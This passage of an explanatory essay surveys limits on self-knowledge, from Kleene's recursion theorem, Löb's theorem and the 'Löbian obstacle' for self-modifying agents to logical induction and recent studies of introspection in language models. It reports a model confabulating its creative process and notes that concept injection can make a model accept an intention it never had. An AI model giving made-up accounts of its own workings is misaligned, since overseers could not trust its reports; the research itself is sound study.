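They conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory" in people and all other systems. To confabulate is to give a made-up account of oneself while sincerely believing it. They cite a study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose subjects explained their own behaviour using commonly held theories about why people do things rather than its actual causes. The study is good evidence that people sometimes confabulate, but it is independent of the theorem, which does not imply that every account a system gives of itself is made up.

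### Programs that hold their own text

A program built by Kleene's method is a good test of this conclusion. Suppose a program doubles any digit from 0 to 9. A programmer can add a command, "table", which makes the program obtain its own text, run it on each of the ten digits and print the results. The table completely and correctly describes how the program responds to digits. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only a method that works for every program.

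This account is accurate because the program's construction guarantees that the text it obtains is its own. The program is therefore an example of a system that contains a correct and complete account of how one of its parts works, which Theorem 1 does not rule out.

But the theorem is about what a system can find out by observing, and the program did not get its text by observation. Fields and colleagues accept that systems can have models of themselves, but say the theorem rules out building those models from the system's own observations or testing them against those observations. They also call such models "confabulatory", which goes further, since a model can be accurate even if the system using it cannot check it.

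The part about checking is largely right. Suppose somebody edits the program so that it triples digits, but leaves the stored description unchanged. The "table" command now prints the wrong numbers. The program could detect this by running its working part on all ten digits and comparing the results with the table. But somebody may also have edited the part that makes the comparison, or added a counter that changes the output after a million uses. No finite number of comparisons rules out every such change.

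Even so, a self-model can be useful without being complete or guaranteed. Bongard's four-legged robot learned to walk using a model of its body that it had built and tested by moving. The claim that systems cannot build or test self-models in this way is literally false of that robot, though it is true if it means that the robot's tests could not guarantee a complete model.

Fields and colleagues also apply the theorem to artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between their units. They argue that no such network can represent to itself whether it is being trained or used. In their view, sending the network a signal that indicates which is happening would have no effect, because the signal would stay constant throughout training and constant throughout use. But the signal would have one value in training and another in use, so a network could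 respond to the difference. The network would still have to rely on whoever sends the signal.

### Supplied and self-obtained descriptions

The two results are compatible because having a description of oneself is different from finding one. Calude, Campbell and colleagues, in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, trace this distinction to von Neumann. A system's description of itself is "passive" if something outside supplies it and "active" if the system works it out by inspecting itself. A finite system can contain a complete passive description and use it to simulate itself, but in general it cannot obtain a complete one actively.

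Calude and colleagues give two reasons. The first is the effect in the box with two hidden bits, where learning one thing destroys the chance to learn another. The second is that no program can work out the rule behind every sequence of outputs that follows a rule. As with the contrary machine, for any predictor that always gives an answer, another program can run it and print the opposite of the predicted digit at each step. That program's output follows a definite rule, but the predictor is wrong every time.

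Svozil makes the same distinction. He uses Kleene's theorem to prove that a system capable of running any program can contain a complete description of itself, but adds that how to obtain the description is "an altogether different issue".

| | Supplied from outside | Obtained by observing oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Can it be complete? | Yes, for the design | Sometimes, if the system already knows enough about what it might find |
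| What could guarantee it? | The way somebody built the system | Nothing in the observations alone |
| How does it go wrong? | The system changes, or the supplier made a mistake | The tests miss something |

A system may be given a description of itself and still be unable to use it. Almost every cell in a person's body contains a copy of the genome they inherited from their parents, but nobody can read it by introspection. Biologists had to discover how to read genomes with instruments, as they would study any other molecule. Kleene's program, by contrast, can use its own text because its programmer made that text available to its calculations.

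Many self-descriptions combine information the system obtains by inspecting itself with information supplied from outside. A program can read its own code from memory and may obtain every character. Moore's theorem does not apply directly, because the program is not a black box to itself. But the program's description of itself is correct only if that region of memory holds the code that is running and the memory chip returns what is stored there. Rereading the memory cannot establish either condition, because a faulty chip could return the same wrong characters each time. The chip's designer can supply the missing information, and an engineer with other instruments can check it.

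Bongard's robot also combined supplied information with its own experiments. Its builders supplied information about its parts, which limited the bodies it had to consider. They could instead have supplied a complete drawing of its body, and the robot could have walked without experimenting. But the drawing would have become wrong when they removed part of a leg, and the robot would have had to move to detect the error.

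## Trusting one's own reasoning

Bongard's robot can check a model of its body by moving and comparing the result with the model's prediction, but an inquirer who wants to check a whole method of inquiry may have no other method to check it with.

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver called Roxanne, who trusts her car's fuel gauge although she has no evidence that it works. When the gauge shows full, she concludes that the tank is full, and from this she infers that the gauge was right this time. After ten readings, all counted as correct in this way, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

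Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used it to criticise reliabilism, the view that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge happens to be reliable, reliabilism implies that Roxanne knows the tank is full each time she reads it. She also knows what the gauge shows, because she can see it. She can therefore deduce that the gauge was right all ten times, and generalise that it is reliable. So she apparently knows that the gauge is reliable, although she has never compared it with anything. Vogel thought that nobody could gain knowledge so easily.

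Roxanne would count ten correct readings whether the gauge worked or was stuck on full. Her record is equally probable either way, so it gives her no reason to change her mind about the gauge. Suppose instead that she had checked each reading by dipping a stick into the tank, and that a faulty gauge would agree with the stick half the time. If the gauge were faulty, ten agreements in a row would have had a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

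We can check what we see by touching things, reading instruments or looking again, but all of these checks rely on the senses. William Alston called an argument that uses such checks to show that the senses are reliable epistemically circular. The conclusion isn't one of the premises, but we have to assume it in practice to get them. Alston accepted that such an argument can justify its conclusion, provided that the senses are in fact reliable. He admitted that it doesn't help anyone find out whether they are, since a fortune-teller could use a crystal ball in the same way to confirm that the crystal ball is reliable.

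Ernest Sosa was more optimistic. Any being, however capable, would have to use some of its ways of forming beliefs to justify them all, so Sosa did not count this circularity as a defect in human reasoning. He distinguished animal knowledge, which requires only a reliable ability, from reflective knowledge, which also requires a coherent picture of how one comes to know things. The same abilities produce this picture, but its parts can support one another.

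Sosa's coherence provides some evidence of reliability if the parts could have failed to fit together. If Roxanne's gauge still showed full after 300 miles without refueling, she would have a reason to distrust it. A system can therefore use its own methods to get some evidence about its own reliability, as long as the test would probably have come out differently if the methods were bad. It can't get a guarantee this way, because some faults wouldn't show up in any test.

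### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Mathematical proof doesn't depend on gauges or eyesight, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that it can't provide the guarantee. If a set of axioms is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and could be listed by a program, it does not prove the sentence of arithmetic that expresses its own consistency.

Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would give little reason to trust it, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its consistency. The theorem's more serious consequence is that a weaker system we already trust can't supply the proof either. If basic arithmetic could prove that a more powerful theory was consistent, that theory could use the same proof for itself, which the theorem rules out.

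Löb's theorem extends this from consistency to truth. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that the system can prove □p → p, where □p means "the system can prove p", only if it can already prove p. A consistent system therefore cannot prove □p → p for every sentence p, though we might expect a good system to accept it.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof and four conditions that it needs:

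- **Self-reference:** there is a sentence A such that the system proves A ↔ (□A → p). In words, A is equivalent to "if I can prove A, then p". The diagonal lemma provides it.
- **Recording:** if the system proves something, it also proves that it can prove it.
- **Consequence:** the system proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- **Introspection:** the system proves □p → □□p.

A slightly shortened version of the proof goes like this:

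1. Suppose that the system proves □p → p.
2. By Self-reference, it proves A → (□A → p).
3. By Recording, it proves that it can prove the sentence in step 2. Using Consequence twice, it then proves □A → (□□A → □p).
4. By Introspection, it proves □A → □□A. Together with step 3, this gives □A → □p.
5. Steps 1 and 4 give □A → p.
6. This is equivalent to A, so the system has proved A.
7. By Recording, it proves □A.
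8. Steps 5 and 7 give p.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we let p be "0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that the system is consistent. A system that proves this therefore also proves 0 = 1. Löb's theorem also answers Leon Henkin's question about whether a sentence H that asserts its own provability is provable. The system proves that H is equivalent to □H, so it proves □H → H and therefore H.

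The proof also works for belief if we read □ as "I believe". In the most common logic of belief, an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it has them, and never believes a contradiction. It also believes the logic's axioms, including that it never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that if the agent's language contains sentences like A, it follows from Löb's theorem that the agent does believe a contradiction. This result only requires an agent that notices what it believes and is sure that its beliefs are consistent, whereas Bolander's theorem about perfect introspection required one that notices what it does not believe.

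Löb's theorem can also be useful. Suppose two programs can read each other's text, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Each program's choice depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem implies that both will cooperate if they search for a proof for long enough. Let p be "both cooperate". If p has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so p is true. Both programs' axioms prove this conditional, □p → p, so by Löb's theorem they also prove p. Ahrenbach cites a result of this kind.

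### Relying on later proofs

An agent that acts on proofs will want to rely on the proofs it finds later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why this is difficult, and *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains their argument with two agents that use the same axioms. Agent A builds agent B to help it achieve a goal, and programs B to act only after proving that the action will achieve it.

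A doesn't know which action B will choose, or it wouldn't need B. To be certain that B will help, A has to prove, for every action B might choose, that if B proves the action will achieve the goal, then it will. Each of these statements has the form □p → p. By Löb's theorem, A can prove one only if it can prove that the action will achieve the goal, so it would have to do all of B's work in advance. The same is true if B is A's future self.

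A can trust B in this sense if B uses weaker axioms. For example, A might have an extra axiom that everything B's axioms prove is true. But if B then builds C, C's axioms must be weaker still. This is a problem for tiling, which LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes as an agent creating similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that the agent should believe that its logic leads to true conclusions, and keep this belief outside the logic. People rely on their own reasoning without proving that it is sound, and the article recommends that an agent do the same and revise the belief when experience goes against it. A commenter objects that this only moves the problem from the logic, L, to L′, which is L combined with the belief that L is sound. An agent that uses L′ can trust an agent that uses only L, but it can't trust an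 agent like itself, which also uses L′.

The objection seems right about a series of successors. A's belief is enough if B only has to prove things in L and act on them, but if B also has to build C and rely on C's proofs, B needs the same belief, so A has to trust L′. The article is still right that an agent can't get this trust from logic alone and has to test its reasoning against the world.

The severity of the obstacle depends on what the agent may change. In a comment on the research agenda *Seeking Collaborators*, a reader agrees that the problem matters for systems that improve themselves without limit, but prefers to study systems that keep one part of their learning method fixed. Such a system could become very capable without having to approve a replacement for that part.

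### Machines that know their own program

The same limits affect a machine that knows what program it is. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorems that the human mind is not a machine. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1967 that we might be machines without being able to find out which ones. William Reinhardt later made the possibilities precise, and *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) presents them together. K is everything an ideal reasoner knows, and Th(Mₑ) is everything program number e lists.

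| Thesis | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Some program lists exactly what I know | ∃e (K = Th(Mₑ)) |
| Strong | I know that some program does | K ∃e (K = Th(Mₑ)) |
| Super strong | There is a program of which I know that it does | ∃e K (K = Th(Mₑ)) |

Reinhardt showed that the super strong thesis is inconsistent with standard assumptions about knowledge, including that the reasoner knows it is truthful. A reasoner is truthful if it knows only true sentences, and it knows this about itself if it knows "if I know p, then p" for each sentence p. Suppose a machine knows it is program 57. It can then replace "I know p" with "program 57 lists p", which is a claim about numbers. This turns its knowledge operator into a predicate, so the diagonal lemma gives a knower sentence, and the contradiction in Montague's theorem follows.

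Reinhardt conjectured that the strong thesis is consistent with the same assumptions, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. A machine can therefore know both that it is truthful and that it is some machine, as long as it doesn't know which one. The proof was hard and used deep results about infinite numbers. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) attributes the difficulty to the requirement that the machine know its own truthfulness.

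Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, dropped that requirement and built a machine that knows exactly which program it is. The construction uses Kleene's recursion theorem:

1. For each number n, write down a set of axioms. They include arithmetic, some basic principles about knowledge, and the claim "I know a sentence exactly when program n lists it". The machine also knows each of these axioms. The set leaves out "if I know p, then p".
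2. A program can list everything that follows from these axioms. Its text depends on n, so call it program f(n).
3. By Kleene's theorem, there is an n for which programs n and f(n) list the same sentences.
4. For this n, program n lists exactly what the machine knows, so the machine's claim about its own program is true.

The other axioms are also true, so everything that follows from the axioms is true and the machine is truthful. We can see this from outside, but the machine doesn't know it.

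| What a truthful machine knows about itself | Is this possible? |
|---|---|
| That it is truthful, and that it is some program | Yes (Carlson) |
| Exactly which program it is | Yes (Alexander) |
| That it is truthful, and exactly which program it is | No (Reinhardt) |

Alexander's later *Self-referential theories* (2020) helps to explain the difference. It shows that "I am some machine" stays true however much we add to a machine's knowledge, as long as a program can still list all of it. So we can add "if I know p, then p" without making the machine wrong about being a machine. But "I am program 57" can become false when we add knowledge, because a machine that knows more needs a different program to list what it knows.

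These results apply to ideal machines that know everything that follows from their axioms. They don't prevent an ordinary program from reading its own text and having good evidence that it is usually right.

Machines can also know things about one another. Suppose an endless series of robots is numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Alexander proves that each robot can know the exact program of every robot, including its own, and know that all the lower-numbered robots are truthful, without knowing that it is truthful itself. Alternatively, each can know that it and all the lower-numbered robots are truthful, but know the exact programs of only the lower-numbered ones.

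Both arrangements need a ranking that doesn't go down forever, at least if the robots know some basic facts about ordinals. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other counting numbers, followed by ω + 1 and so on. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) represents ordinals with programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. A program that prints only programs that stand for ordinals stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of those. For example, a program that prints only the program for 0 stands for 1, and one that keeps printing the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on stands for ω.

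Suppose agent A knows agent B's exact program and knows that B is truthful. A can write a program that runs B and prints every program that B knows to stand for an ordinal. Because A knows that B is truthful, it knows that each printed program stands for an ordinal, and therefore that the new program does too. The new program's ordinal is greater than all those B recognises, so if we rank agents by the ordinals they recognise, A ranks above B. No sequence of ordinals decreases forever, so there is no endless sequence of agents in which each knows the next one's program and knows that it is truthful. Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this argument doesn't use a self-referential sentence.

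Alexander treats the ranking as a measure of intelligence and the result as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. This evidence is weak, because engineers seldom know that everything a machine concludes will be true. A machine could still build a more capable successor, as long as it didn't know both the successor's exact program and that all the successor's conclusions would be true.

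### Probabilities instead of proofs

So far, trust has meant certainty. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied a system that assigns a probability P(p) to every sentence p, including sentences about P. They required it to satisfy a reflection principle for all fractions a and b:

if a < P(p) < b, then P("a < P(p) < b") = 1

In words, the system can determine its own probabilities to any precision, but not exactly. This inexactness prevents a paradox. Let H be the sentence "The system gives H a probability below 0.5." The only consistent value of P(H) is 0.5, as with the program that queries a reflective oracle about itself. If P(H) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that and therefore of H, so P(H) would be 1. A value above 0.5 leads to a similar contradiction. When P(H) is exactly 0.5, the system is certain that P(H) lies between 0.499 and 0.501,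 or within any narrower range around 0.5, but it can't determine whether P(H) is below 0.5.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem because the probabilities serve many of the purposes of a truth predicate.

Christiano and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable probabilities exist. The proof doesn't show how to compute them, as the announcement *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges. The reflection principle also describes the system from outside, and we might want the system itself to believe it. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the system can be certain that its probabilities are coherent, but must give a probability of zero to the claim that they are both coherent and satisfy an inner version of the principle.

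Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* adapts Kripke's theory of truth to probability. It expresses introspection with a truth predicate, so that the system is certain of claims about its own probabilities when those claims are true in Kripke's sense.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that can assign probabilities to sentences before they are proved or disproved. The program, called a logical inductor, revises its probabilities every day as a slow theorem prover supplies it with more proved sentences. If it finds no quick way to predict the distant digits of π, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to each claim that a particular digit is 7.

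The method imitates a stock market. Each sentence is a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the inductor's probability for the sentence is the price. The traders are simple programs that look for mistakes in the prices. If p and "not p" together cost less than a dollar, a trader can buy both and make a profit, whatever p is about. The inductor must set its prices so that no efficient trader with a limited budget can make unlimited profits.

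Each day the program combines a growing number of traders into one large trader. It then looks for prices at which this trader can make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as long as a small change in price never makes a trader jump from buying to selling. This condition also made correct public forecasts possible.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor learns what its own probabilities are. Suppose we ask it every day whether its current probability for some sentence is above 70%. It eventually becomes nearly certain of the right answer, except when the probability is extremely close to 70%.

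Liar-like sentences are an exception of this kind. A friend with a scanner that reads your beliefs might ask how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten tomorrow morning. If you become confident that you will, your probability is above 80% and the claim looks false, but if you become confident that you won't, your probability is low and the claim looks true. For the inductor, traders buy a share in such a sentence when it costs less than 80 cents and sell when it costs more. Over a series of these sentences, the price settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below.

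The inductor also comes to trust the axioms it reasons from, if they are consistent. For any computable rule that sets a proof length for each day, however fast the lengths grow, the inductor becomes nearly certain that no proof of that length or shorter derives a contradiction from the axioms. It can learn to trust axioms stronger than its own in the same way. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because the inductor learns from patterns instead of proving the axioms consistent. It also never becomes certain that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction.

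A program that assumed every theory was consistent until somebody found a contradiction would pass this test too. But Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if a simple program lists a series of inconsistent theories, the inductor learns to distrust them, often long before anyone could find the contradictions. Its trust is therefore better founded than Roxanne's trust in her gauge.

Two further results are about the inductor's future beliefs. The probability it gives a sentence today is close to the average, by its current estimate, of the probabilities it might give that sentence later. It won't give a sentence 30% today while expecting to find it almost certain tomorrow. And its probability for a sentence, conditional on later giving that sentence more than 95%, is at least about 95%, even if it now gives the sentence a low probability.

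This is a weaker version of what Löb's theorem forbids. Instead of "if I prove p, then p", the inductor accepts something like "if I become confident of p, then p is probably true". It makes sensible exceptions. Let q be "next week I will give q a probability below 50%". If the inductor supposes that it will give q exactly 50%, it now considers q almost certainly false, as it should. If it supposes only that next week's probability will be extremely close to 50%, it now gives q a probability of about 50%.

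### Speed and other open problems

These guarantees hold only in the long run. The inductor's accuracy improves over a series of similar questions, so an agent with a deadline for one important decision can't be sure that it will have learned enough in time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal" and do not intend the program for practical use.

They also prove that no program can calculate, for every sentence, how long we would have to wait. Suppose a program could take a sentence p and a level such as 99%, and name a day after which p's probability is always above that level if p has a proof. We could then find out whether any given sentence has a proof by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof of p. The other looks for a level that p's probability fails to exceed on some day after the one named for that level. If p has a proof, the first search succeeds.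 If it has none, p's probability never approaches 100%, so the second search succeeds. But no program can determine for every sentence whether it has a proof.

A faster computer wouldn't fix all of the inductor's limitations. There is no way to make it focus its computation on the question a decision depends on. It also has no guarantees for its answers about what would follow if something provably false were true. An agent may need such answers to compare its options, because a deterministic agent may be able to prove that it won't take most of them.

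Researchers have continued to look for agents that can approve their own modifications. The working notes *Tiling Without Omniscience* consider an agent that makes errors about which action its future self will think best. In the proof they discuss, an error adds at most its own size to the final result. But the agent still has to learn to make the error vanish, and the notes don't show that it will.

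In practice, programs that rewrite themselves use tests instead of proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, changes its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes more recent coding agents that edit their own code and keep building on the versions that score best on programming tasks. The tasks are an outside check, but they measure how well a version programs now, which Wang and colleagues found can be a poor guide to how good its later modifications will be. They therefore judge a version by how well its descendants perform.

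## What language models can report about their own workings

Wang and colleagues judged their coding agents by external tests. Asking a language model how it reached a conclusion or how sure it is seems quicker, and a chatbot will usually give a fluent first-person answer. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including people's accounts of their own thoughts, so they can produce such an answer whether or not it matches anything inside them.

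In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. In the last of the description's six steps, the model claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times" and adjusted the rhythm. The description would suit a human poet much better than the model, which had no voice and had produced the poem word by word without revising it.

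A true report can be just as uninformative. A model may correctly report that it is a language model, but it may have learned this from its training data, as it learned the capital of Peru. The important test is whether a report depends on the model's internal states, or whether an observer could have reached it from the same inputs and outputs. Privileged access is the philosophical term for a way of knowing one's own states that such an observer lacks. For example, a person can know she is hungry without observing her own behavior, while everyone else has to go by what she does and says.

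Anyone with a copy of the whole network can run it and examine its internal states, so none of them is hidden from every possible observer. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) therefore limit the observer's computation in their definition of introspection. On their view, a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

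### Reading a setting from one's own text

Comșa and Shanahan prefer a "lightweight" definition, which requires only that a report accurately describes an internal state and that the state helps cause the report. The elephant poem fails this test, but they think a model's report of its sampling temperature can pass. Whoever runs the model sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The model cannot look up this setting or learn its value for a particular conversation from its training data.

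Researchers asked an older model, Gemini Pro 1.0, whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it said the temperature was relatively low, citing how consistent and focused its recent answers had been. At a high setting, it rambled, starting by denying that it had such a parameter. When the researchers had it first write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that, it could infer the setting correctly. The temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report, so a causal chain connected the model's state to its report.

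Song and colleagues object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and reports a fever, his report is accurate and his fever helped to cause it, but he has not introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

They repeated the experiment with four newer models from OpenAI and Google, using temperatures from 0 to 2 and varying the request. Whatever the actual temperature, the models nearly always reported a high one when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. In a second experiment, a model judging its own sentence did no better than a different model shown the same request and sentence, and neither did better than guessing.

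This doesn't show that the original answers were lucky, because Gemini Pro 1.0 was no longer available and its writing had varied more with temperature than its successor's. But even a model that always got the answer right in this way would have no privileged access, since anyone can read the text it uses as evidence. Comșa and Shanahan don't claim otherwise. The dispute is mainly about what counts as "introspection", and the stricter definition is more useful to someone who wants to learn things from a model's reports that its text doesn't already reveal.

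### Predicting one's own answers

A model might have an advantage over observers when the question is about text it has not yet written. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as what the second letter of their reply would be if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the experimenters could check its answer by giving it the unfinished sentence in a separate conversation.

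Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on sets of prompts not in the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained each model on another model's behaviour to see whether, with the same evidence, it could predict that behaviour as well as the other model could.

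| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in capability alone cannot explain the result. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap, and its accuracy levelled off at 35.2%. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

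In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about its old behaviour would have matched the old behaviour more often.

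One possible explanation is that the model simulates itself. When asked for the second letter of the answer it would give, it may first work out "Fuji" and then extract the letter, all within a single computation. A whole story is too much to simulate in one step, which would explain why the models failed at questions about longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

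If the explanation is correct, it is a slight problem for the definition based on the amount of computation, because a third party with access to the model could give it the unfinished sentence and read the second letter of its output with about the same amount. Binder and colleagues accept that their task has no practical use for this reason. They have shown that a model can use information about itself that another model did not learn from 30,000 examples, but not that it can inspect how it works, since it may only be working out internally what it would otherwise write.

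### Comparing a model with its near twin

The two models in the table also differ in their training data and design, so each might predict the other poorly for reasons unrelated to introspection. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, addressed this by including nearly identical models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and gave none of them special training.

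A language model assigns a probability to every string of words, which gives a direct measure of its preferences. Given a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ only slightly, the direct preference is:

log(probability of the first sentence) − log(probability of the second)

The experimenters also asked each model which of two sentences was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. They then calculated how well each model's answers matched the preferences shown by its own probabilities and by those of every other model. If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model.

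They did not. Across 294 pairs of sentences on which models disagreed, the match depended on how similar two models were, and being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity. The match was always weak, with correlations no higher than 0.25. Most models still judged the sentences well both ways, so they had understood the question. The results were the same when the models had to choose the next word in news articles, encyclopedia entries, nonsense sentences and random lists of words.

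These results are compatible with Binder and colleagues' because their models also did badly before training. Song and colleagues suggest that a model uses different knowledge to answer questions about grammar than to produce sentences. Similarly, people who speak a language well can describe its rules wrongly. A better test would be to train a nearly identical model on the first model's behaviour and compare the two models' predictions, but nobody did this in these two studies. The experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed comes closest, since the old and new versions were very similar and the predictions followed the new one.

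### Placing a concept inside the network

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid the problem of visible cues by changing a model's internal state while leaving the text as it was. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the numbers that pass from one layer to the next are its activations. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a method called concept injection:

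1. Record the model's activations when somebody asks it to talk about a word, such as "dust".
2. Subtract its average activations for other words. What remains is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents dust.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into it and will do so on some trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought, and add the dust vector to its activations while it reads the question and answers.

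The model succeeded if it reported an injected thought before mentioning dust, correctly named the concept and wrote coherently. The report had to come first because the vector also makes the model more likely to write about dust, and the model could then identify the concept from its own text. An observer who saw only the question could not know what Lindsey had injected.

When words were injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials across 50 different words. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Many failures were odd. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the injection was too strong, the model wrote about the concept as if it were real, or produced garbled text.

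Lindsey checked several simpler explanations. The injections did not increase the model's yes answers to unrelated questions, which counts against a general bias toward saying yes. The model also still succeeded 18% of the time when the instructions let it discuss any concept if it detected nothing, so it had no need to claim a detection as an excuse to write about the injected concept. However, when the experiment was not explained to the model, only 2 of 50 answers to "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" suggested any awareness of the concept.

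In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's previous answer, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the bread vector into the model's activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the model's account of its intentions must have depended partly on its earlier activations. The experiment also shows that someone can make the model accept an intention it never had.

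Lindsey adds that most of the colourful detail in these reports may be made up. The experiment can verify that the model correctly detected an injection and identified the concept, but not that the concept felt "overly intense". Lindsey also requires a model to represent the fact that it has a thought before reporting it, rather than just putting the thought into words, but says the experiments give only indirect evidence that models do this.

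### Noticing that something is unusual

In Lindsey's trials, the activations were unusual exactly when the experimenters had injected a concept. A model that could detect only that something was odd would therefore have detected injections as well as one that could recognise an intervention. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated these abilities by adding trials without an injection, in which the user's message told the model that it was obsessed with a concept.

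| Trial | Is something unusual? | Has anyone altered the activations directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | No | No |
| Injected concept | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt about an obsession | Yes | No |

The experimenters could not test the Claude models, whose activations only Anthropic can alter, so they used open models. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But both models also often answered "injection" to the prompts about an obsession. When the experimenters added a third answer for a manipulated prompt, Llama did little better than chance and often chose "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

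The result undermines the claim that these models recognize interventions as interventions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the models have no access to their own states. A system could register what it is thinking about without knowing where the thought came from, just as people often can't tell whether a tune is in their heads because they heard it that morning.

Singh and colleagues also require more than privileged access. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be reliable and would depend on internal states, but nothing in the rule would represent those states as the system's own. Similarly, a robot that prints a question whenever a search fails differs from one that stores the sentence "I do not know where the striped block is." We cannot tell from correct answers alone which kind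 of system produced them, so researchers would also have to examine its internal mechanism.

### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection on trials without one. On trials with one, Qwen's rate of detection in coherent answers reached 53.9% at the best layer, but it named the correct concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer.

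Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the experimenters had injected. If the models had partial information about the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, as "sand" is to "dust".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual largely without identifying what it is. They argue that the models sometimes name the right concept later because the injected vector makes them more likely to write about it. Two further experiments support this. When the researchers placed the concept's name in the model's earlier reply, correct naming improved more than detection did. The model also named the concept far less often when they stopped the injection before it began its answer.

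They also found signs of a bias towards saying yes. At one layer and strength, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so the bias doesn't account for every detection. But at many other layers, it was as likely to report an injected thought in a different model as in itself.

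The models' answers may also understate what they detect. Lederman and Mahowald estimated the odds of each answer at each layer and found that an injection often raised the odds of "yes" in the middle layers by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even when later layers suppressed the signal and the model answered "no".

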